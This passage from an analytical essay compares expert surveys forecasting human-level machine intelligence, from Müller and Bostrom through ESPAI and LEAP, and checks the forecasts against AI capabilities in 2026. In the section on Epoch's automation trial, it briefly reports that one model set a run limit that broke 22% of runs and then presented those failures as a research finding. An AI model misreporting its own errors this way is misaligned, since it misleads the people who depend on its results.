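Two years later Sandberg and Bostrom gave an anonymous paper form to the audience of their Winter Intelligence conference, and 35 people (41%) returned it. Their median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Müller and Bostrom called this group "a bit more guarded" than the one at AGI-09, although the two audiences overlapped a good deal. The surveys asked different questions and had only 21 and 35 respondents, so there could easily be no real difference between the groups' views.

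AI Impacts has collected other early polls. In 2005 William Bainbridge asked 26 technology experts when AI would be able to do everything a human brain does, and AI Impacts gives their median answer as 2085. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes a 2007 poll by Bruce Klein as a blogger's poll of his readers.

| Year | Who answered | Number | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
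| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Adult human level | Middle answer about 2022 |
| 2005 | Technology experts | 26 | Replicating the functions of a brain | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 audience | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | 81% after 2056 or never |
| 2009 | AGI-09 participants | 21 | Turing test | 2040 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 participants | 21 | Nobel-level research | 2045 |
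| 2011 | Winter Intelligence audience | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
| 2012–13 | AGI group | 72 | Most human professions | Median 2040 |

The predicted dates varied with the audience. People at a meeting about general intelligence expected it within about 40 years, while most of the mixed audience at AI@50, the Dartmouth conference, put it more than 50 years away or ruled it out. But the surveys also asked different questions, and the votes at AI@50 show how much the question alone can affect the answers.

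The effect of the audience can be seen only when different groups answer the same question. In 2012–2013 the AGI group's median wait was about a quarter shorter than that of the most cited authors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a larger difference in 2018. Their regression, which controlled for respondents' jobs, regions and gender, implies that in four of the survey's five scenarios, people at the human-level AI conference gave waits about half as long as people at the two mainstream conferences. For the easiest scenario, in which machines can do half of all paid tasks, the wait was about a third shorter, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). People at the human-level AI conference were also more certain, with a smaller gap between their 10% and 90% dates.

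### The later surveys

Walsh's survey of early 2017 comes closest to a repeat, because he used Müller and Bostrom's definition and their three probabilities. He received answers from 200 authors at two AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and, as non-experts, 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program.

| Walsh's groups | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
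| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Article readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents resembled his non-experts more than his experts. That is true of their pooled median of 2040, but the most cited authors' median of 2050 is halfway between his two groups. Walsh's survey has no response rate, because he doesn't say how many people he invited and he kept sending questionnaires to robotics researchers until he had at least 100 replies. The last dated option on his form was 2100, so his respondents' answers can't distinguish 2109 from 2150, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at 90% dates later than 2100.

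Grace and colleagues ran the first ESPAI survey in May and June 2016, writing to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. The plain median of the fixed-probability answers was 2057.

Grace and colleagues' estimate of 2057 was close to Walsh's estimates of 2061 and 2065, and they took this as a sign that their result also holds for AI experts outside machine learning. They called Walsh's question "almost identical to ours", but Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which Grace and colleagues describe in the same paper as less demanding than their own. If respondents had taken both definitions literally, Walsh's should have produced the earlier date. Either Walsh's experts were more cautious,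 or few people in either survey paid much attention to the definition.

In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 164 of 406 people (40%) gave complete answers. Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence seems to fall between two scenarios in that survey. The median forecast was about 2028 for machines that together do half of all paid tasks, and about 2051 for a single system that does 90% of them.

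In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and in March 2020 they sent some of them a corrected form. They received 524 responses from 2,652 people (20%), but 214 people skipped the forecasting questions, and the date of 2060 is based on answers from 289 people, or 11% of those contacted.

The ESPAI team surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in the summer of 2022 and received 738 responses (a 17% response rate). In October 2023 they expanded the survey to six venues and received 2,778 responses (15%). According to Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

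AI Impacts ran an ESPAI round in 2024, but no newer dates from the survey seem to be public. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the survey's latest figure.

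The most recent forecasts from a large expert panel come from LEAP, which includes scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

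LEAP's definition of AGI covers only work that is mainly non-physical. In every such occupation, a commercial system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a human.

| Survey | Responses (rate) | Event | Even chance | Years away | How the date was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
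| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all | 170 (31%) | Most professions | 2040 | 28 | Median of dated answers |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 only | 29 (29%) | Most professions | 2050 | 38 | Median of dated answers |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, more cheaply | 2061 | 45 | Mean of fitted curves |
| Walsh 2017, AI authors | 200 (unknown) | Most professions | 2061 | 44 | Interpolated median |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 (40%) | 90% of paid tasks, one system | 2051 | 33 | Median |
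| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 | Median curve parameters |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task, more cheaply | 2060 | 38 | Mean of fitted curves |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, more cheaply | 2047 | 24 | Mean of fitted curves |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | not given | 90% of non-physical tasks, every such occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 | Median |

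(The years away are the date minus the year of the survey, starting from 2012 for Müller and Bostrom.)

### Which dates can be compared

The three ESPAI dates are the safest to compare, because the team used nearly the same questions and combined the answers in the same way, and the wider list of venues in 2023 made little difference. The change from 2060 to 2047 is also very unlikely to be due to chance among people who answered in the fixed-probability form (p = 0.0001). Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, then, AI researchers came to expect HLMI sooner.

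It is less clear why respondents brought their forecasts forward. ChatGPT and two much-publicised open letters about the dangers of AI were released between the two surveys, so respondents may have reacted to the systems or to the publicity. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. But respondents already expected most of these tasks to be less than ten years away, so those forecasts could not move much earlier.

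The figure most comparable to Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the plain median of 2057 from the 2016 ESPAI. The ESPAI definition is much harder to meet, so even this 17-year gap doesn't show that the 2016 respondents were more cautious.

According to Adamczewski, the median ESPAI answer to the fixed-probability question in 2023 was 20 years, which means 2043. In 2012–2013 the TOP100 group of most cited authors had given 2050 for an easier event. Differences in the definition can't explain this, because the harder event should have the later date. Mainstream researchers in 2023 therefore expected faster progress than the TOP100 group had, unless the 29 people in that group were untypical.

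Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys that gave a date for human-level AI, the first from 1972. They found that most results used to fall between 2035 and 2050, but most since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, which they describe as forecasts shifting further into the future. But the first ESPAI survey, which used a strict definition and a list of mainstream authors, also took place in 2016. The dates alone therefore don't show how much of the shift came from experts changing their minds.

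LEAP's date of 2050 is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, so the difference does not show that experts became slightly more cautious between 2023 and 2026. The LEAP date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance, while ESPAI's dates include no allowance for "never". LEAP's overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 / 80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, or about 2057.

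Other features of the LEAP question could make the date earlier or later. Leaving out physical work makes AGI easier to reach, while the 90th-percentile requirement makes it harder. Panelists also had to forecast a majority opinion, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 may give a later date because they think half of the panel will go on disputing it for years. The LEAP result is therefore not evidence that opinion has shifted toward later dates since 2023. The panel's answers to a repeated question suggest a shift toward earlier ones.

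Forecasters with a different background can still give a very different answer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters of the AI Futures Project all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. That is a narrower achievement than LEAP's AGI, and they wrote six months later, after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Still, the difference in definition alone can't easily explain a gap of more than 20 years.

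Müller and Bostrom give another reason to distrust such dates: predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. The surveys don't fit this pattern well. The middle answer was 50 years in 1972, 28 in 2012–2013 and 45 in 2016. The ESPAI respondents gave almost the same calendar date in 2022 as in 2016, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 38. If they had answered 45 years again, the date would have moved to 2067.

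### "Weird futurist conferences"

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, welcomed the 2016 ESPAI survey because, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, it "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". He thought the 2016 survey was a good cross-section of mainstream opinion. He disclosed that its lead author was his girlfriend, but he gave enough figures for readers to check his remark.

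The word "oversample" is fair for the AGI group, which received a fifth of the invitations and supplied 42% of the responses. "Futurist" fits less well, because AGI-12 was mainly a technical meeting and the Thessaloniki conference was a philosophical one. The Thessaloniki participants also gave almost the same date as the most cited authors.

Alexander used the remark to explain why the 2016 dates were later, although AI had progressed faster than people expected. He saw that the definitions differed, but he doubted that experts would be so consistent, and he thought it more likely that the earlier sample included people from "wackier" branches of the field. This explanation accounts for part of the difference. The most cited authors gave 2050, so using them instead of the pooled sample covers 10 of the 17 years between 2040 and 2057. Measured as waiting times, it covers 10 of 13, since the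 waits were 28 years for the pooled sample, 38 for the most cited authors and 41 in 2016. (Alexander gives the 2016 result as 2062, evidently because he counted the 45 years from 2017, when the paper appeared.)

Walsh's survey supports Alexander's doubt about the definitions. Among mainstream AI authors, the median was 2061 with the easy definition and 2057 with the strict one, so strictness seems to have made little difference when each person saw only one version. But the survey also weakens the explanation based on who was sampled. Walsh's AI authors and the TOP100 group both came from outside the "wacky" conferences and had the same definition, yet their medians were 11 years apart, slightly more than the gap between the TOP100 and AGI groups.

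A mainstream sample can also contain larger divisions than the one Alexander worried about. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap is more than four times the gap between the medians of the AGI and TOP100 groups. Neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates. The same regional difference appeared in 2019, and a much smaller one appeared in 2023. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask where respondents had studied, so nobody can check whether their groups differed for this reason.

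Alexander's point holds best for the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. The ESPAI medians for this (50% in 2016 and 60% later) are close to the TOP100 group's 50% and far from the AGI group's 90%. For the first 2 years after HLMI, the differences are small. The middle half of the 2016 ESPAI respondents answered between 1% and 25%, a range that includes the medians of all four groups from 2012–2013. The ESPAI median for these 2 years was 10% in all three surveys, even though the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 24 between 2016 and 2023.

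Answers to two other ESPAI questions also depended on what was supposed to happen quickly. The median probability of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress was 20% within 2 years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years, higher than for machines vastly better than people. Respondents also judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median response gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Alexander was puzzled that people rated the argument so highly and the 2-year outcome so low. This may be partly because the argument allows five years instead of two. It also assumes that AI already does most research, which people may not expect as soon as HLMI arrives.

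### What a true repeat would need

Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating "this exact questionnaire" later, but nobody seems to have done so. Walsh used the same definition with different people, and the ESPAI researchers changed both the definition and the sample. The chapter's appendix contains the questionnaire and the invitation, so the wording would be easy to repeat.

A repeat of the survey would still need a few changes. The menu of years began in 2012, so a new one would have to start later, and it would need an option for people who think HLMI already exists. The list of research approaches looks dated, but it should stay, because everyone in 2012–2013 saw it before naming a year. The invitation would have to change, because it announced a forthcoming book by an author most recipients had probably never heard of, and the book has since made him famous. A neutral sender would be better,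 but a random half of the invitations should carry the old signatures to measure their effect.

Choosing whom to survey is harder. Researchers could apply the old rules again and invite the participants of the latest AGI conference, the members of the Greek association and the hundred most cited authors. Microsoft has retired the search engine that supplied the citation ranking, but another could take its place. The results would show what such groups think now, but the groups would contain different people. A new list of the most cited authors would include many deep learning specialists who were little known in 2012. An earlier median might only mean that optimists had become more highly cited.

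The other option is to survey the same people again, which shows directly whether anyone changed their mind. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies (24%) and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. The new sample's date was almost the same as in 2016, but the returning respondents' date had moved 14 years later. That shift could be chance, and people with a first degree in Asia, who tend to give early dates, were less likely to return.

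Müller and Bostrom would have even fewer people to contact. They could identify the senders of at most 144 of the 170 responses, because the Greek replies came through a mailing list. If 14% of these people gave usable answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey, they would have 20 respondents. They would also need to have kept the list that connects names to answers. Many of the most cited authors were already senior in 2013 and may have retired or died.

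A standing panel avoids most of these losses. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. It matched 264 experts and superforecasters across the two rounds. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the matched participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown the rise in the average but not how many people had raised or lowered their forecasts.

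Anyone repeating the survey should compare each group with its own earlier result. The pooled median could move by up to ten years just because fewer AGI researchers replied.

Comparing separate groups, however, requires more respondents. If answers vary as much as they did in the 2016 ESPAI survey, two pooled samples of 170 would reveal a change four times out of five only if the wait had shrunk by about a third, from 28 years to about 18. For the most cited authors, with 29 answers each time, the wait would have to fall from 38 years to about 14. Inviting thousands of people to the second survey would help only a little, because there would still be only 29 answers from 2013, and the wait would still have to fall by at least half for the change to show up reliably.

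The repeat should also make its results comparable with those of the newer surveys. Within each group, a random half of the respondents could get the 2012 definition of HLMI and the others the ESPAI one, with everything else the same. The difference between the halves would show how many years the stricter ESPAI definition adds, and therefore how much of the 17-year gap between the 2012–2013 and 2016 forecasts came from the definition.

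No survey design can restore the conditions of 2012, when few respondents had reason to think their answers would influence anyone. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Respondents who want a slowdown may now be tempted to give an early date for HLMI, and those who fear regulation may be tempted to give a late one. A surveyor could ask for policy views after asking for dates, and check whether the answers are correlated. A correlation wouldn't prove that respondents had adjusted their dates to influence policy, since people who sincerely expect HLMI soon have more reason to want a slowdown.

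## Checking the predictions against AI in 2026

The date for a 10% chance of HLMI is the only one of the survey's three headline dates that has passed. The pooled median for that date was 2022, and the medians of the four groups ranged from 2020 to 2024. No machine could do most human professions in any of those years. This doesn't refute the respondents, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

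It doesn't show that they judged well either. Forecasters are well calibrated if about a tenth of the events they rate at 10% happen, half of those they rate at 50%, and so on. Checking this takes many separate events, and Müller and Bostrom asked for the date of only one. The 170 responses don't help, because everyone who gave the same date will be right or wrong together. Even with ten unrelated events, each with a true chance of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none happens.

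The 50% date, 2040, is still 14 years away, but the fact that HLMI has not yet arrived is already a reason to move it later. A straight line between the pooled medians gives about a 19% chance of HLMI by the end of 2026. Someone who held these beliefs and learned only that HLMI had not arrived by then should lower the chance of seeing it by 2040 from 50% to (50 − 19) / (100 − 19) = 38%, and move the 50% date to about 2048. Anyone who started from the pooled forecast and still gives 2040 must think that AI has progressed faster than they expected.

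Even in 2040, the result will be only weak evidence of which group forecast better. By the same straight-line method, the AGI group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and the most cited authors gave it 35%. If HLMI exists by then, the result will favour the AGI group by a factor of 50/35, or about 1.4, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the most cited authors by a factor of 65/50, or 1.3.

### Desk work

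AI has come closest to the 2012 definition in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, recent models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so for this kind of work they have passed the "typical human" of the definition.

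The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a horizon of one 40-hour working week into 17 or 92 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon therefore can't be read as a fraction of the distance to HLMI.

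Most professions also include work that a program can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

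Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried handing its own work to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standard they apply to employees, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already handed over the making of basic charts to AI. Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

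The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of desk jobs than a small research group does. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had done in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, gives the best result in July as 16.1%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% in October 2025. Some of the gain came from adding a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The share would have to triple to reach about half of the projects, which may not take long, since it had risen more than sixfold since October.

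Reliability also matters, because a typical professional doesn't fail at half of their tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI, and at how long the tasks are that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports this length as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but only a great many impossible tasks could explain a gap of that size.

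Current models can therefore do many of the tasks in desk jobs, and do some of those tasks better than people can, but they can't yet do most desk jobs from start to finish. A respondent who took "professions" to mean only desk work should still say that HLMI doesn't exist.

### Physical work

Physical work is further behind. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, estimates that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours. Robots and language models together could affect about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time.

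The 80% figure counts tasks, but Müller and Bostrom asked about "most" professions, so it doesn't show that HLMI already exists. Suppose every job has ten tasks, and each task has an 80% chance of being one that machines can do, independently of the others. Machines could then do all ten tasks in only 11% of jobs. The real share would be higher, because tasks in the same job tend to be alike. The figure also combines what many different machines can do, while the definition seems to require a single machine to do the work.

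A general-purpose robot would have to cope with places that nobody had set up for it. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of their trials at chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The rate was 9% with a model that hadn't been trained on Figure's data on human behaviour. Factory robots are more reliable but have narrower jobs. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a maker of sewing robots claims a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric. Its general manager says the robots can't run a whole production process without people.

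Without robots, a machine probably could not do most professions, as HLMI requires. By Anthropic's figures, a little over half of working time goes to tasks that aren't physical. A machine that could do all of these tasks but no physical ones would be close to the boundary of "most" if measured by working hours. But many of those hours belong to jobs such as nursing, which also involve physical work.

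The 2012 definition of HLMI has no condition on cost. Anthropic found that robots are competitive on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling at their past rate. HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense could exist long before then. The ESPAI definition does include cost, so expensive robots could delay HLMI in that sense by decades, unless AI makes robot prices fall much faster than they have in the past.

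Adoption is also a poor guide to ability. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio doesn't mean AI could do six sevenths of the work. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

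HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it therefore doesn't exist in December 2026, and the few respondents who expected it by now, such as Hiroshi Yamakawa, were too early.

### The research approaches

The opening question, about which approaches might contribute the most to HLMI, can only be scored provisionally because nobody has built HLMI. Today's leading models come closest, and their main ingredients are large neural networks, enormous training datasets and hardware far faster than that of 2012.

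| Approach | Respondents who ticked it | Part in today's leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Little direct |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Little direct |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Little direct |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Central |
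| Methods then completely unknown | 32.5% | Arguably the transformer, a network design from 2017 |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Other known methods | 23.7% | Reinforcement learning |

The three central ingredients came fourth, fifth and sixth, behind three approaches that start from the mind or the brain. Fewer than 40% of respondents selected each one, although a neural network had won a major image-recognition contest weeks before the first invitations went out. The survey did not list reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Newsroom America credits this method with the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

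This result is less poor than it looks, because respondents could choose several approaches. The percentages add up to about 470%, so the average person ticked nearly five entries. The gap between cognitive science and neural networks is about 14 people, and many respondents may have ticked both. The approaches also overlap, since neural networks began partly as models of the brain and cognitive scientists helped to develop them. Those who ticked cognitive science therefore weren't entirely wrong.

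A better test would be how many people foresaw that neural networks, data and hardware would work together. The published shares don't show this, because anywhere from none of the respondents to 35.5% could have ticked all three. If each person's three choices had been unrelated, about 5% of respondents, or nine people, would have ticked all three.

(The figure for Bayesian nets, a method for reasoning with probabilities, is probably a misprint. It is 2.6%, but four of 170 people are 2.4% and five are 2.9%. Most of the other percentages fit 169 respondents exactly, and 44 of 169 would be 26.0%, so someone may have put the decimal point in the wrong place.)

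The groups differed most on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors had ticked. No leading model is a copy of a brain, so the most cited authors have the better record on this approach so far. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on any other approach. The AGI researchers evidently weren't much more likely than anyone else to pick neural networks, data or hardware, so their choices give little reason to attribute their early dates to superior insight.

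### Did later surveys prove the sample right?

People who defend the 2040 date can argue that AGI enthusiasts were right and the mainstream was too cautious. Critics said that Müller and Bostrom had asked too many enthusiasts, and the broader ESPAI surveys of 2016 and 2022 did give later dates, 2061 and 2060. But the 2023 survey gave 2047, which is closer to 2040.

The revision is some evidence that the dates from 2016 and 2022 were too late, since researchers chose earlier ones after seeing more capable systems. It also makes 2040 harder to dismiss as an unrealistic guess by conference attendees. But the revision is itself a forecast, and researchers could be as wrong in 2023 as they were in 2016. The 2012 definition was also easier to meet. If the 2023 researchers had used it, they might have given a date before 2040, and the same argument would then show that Müller and Bostrom's sample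 had been too cautious.

The argument is also too broad. Most surveys before 2016 gave dates between 2035 and 2050, so the 2023 revision would vindicate nearly all of them, whatever their methods, along with Walsh's non-experts, whose median was 2039.

A biased sample can land near the truth because bias and accuracy are separate matters. A sample is biased if its answers differ systematically from those of the population it is supposed to represent, but the whole population may be wrong. The sample's total error is the sum of two parts:

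sample's date − true date = (sample's date − field's date) + (field's date − true date)

Suppose a perfectly representative survey in 2012 would have given 2055 for the arrival of HLMI, and self-selection made the sample's estimate 15 years earlier, 2040. If HLMI arrives in 2040, the two errors cancel out, which nobody could have known in 2012. If it arrives in 2070, selection doubles the error from 15 years to 30. The fixed-probability wording could also have contributed to the error.

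The errors could also cancel for reasons other than luck. People may join a community because they have noticed something real, in which case the selection brings in knowledge along with optimism. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI in the strict ESPAI sense by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. They would be a very poor sample of AI researchers, but their forecasts of test scores at the end of 2025 were good.

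| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even these unusually bullish people guessed too low in four of the five cases, though they missed by less than a point on FrontierMath. But those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how closely the tests relate to ordinary work.

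Müller and Bostrom asked nothing that could be checked within a year or two, but a new survey could include questions like these, so that the surveyor could compare the groups without waiting until 2040. Some should be about paid work, such as next year's best score on the Remote Labor Index, because that is closer to the definition of HLMI than a mathematics test. If the participants of an AGI conference repeatedly did better than other researchers on such questions, that would be a reason to give their dates extra weight.
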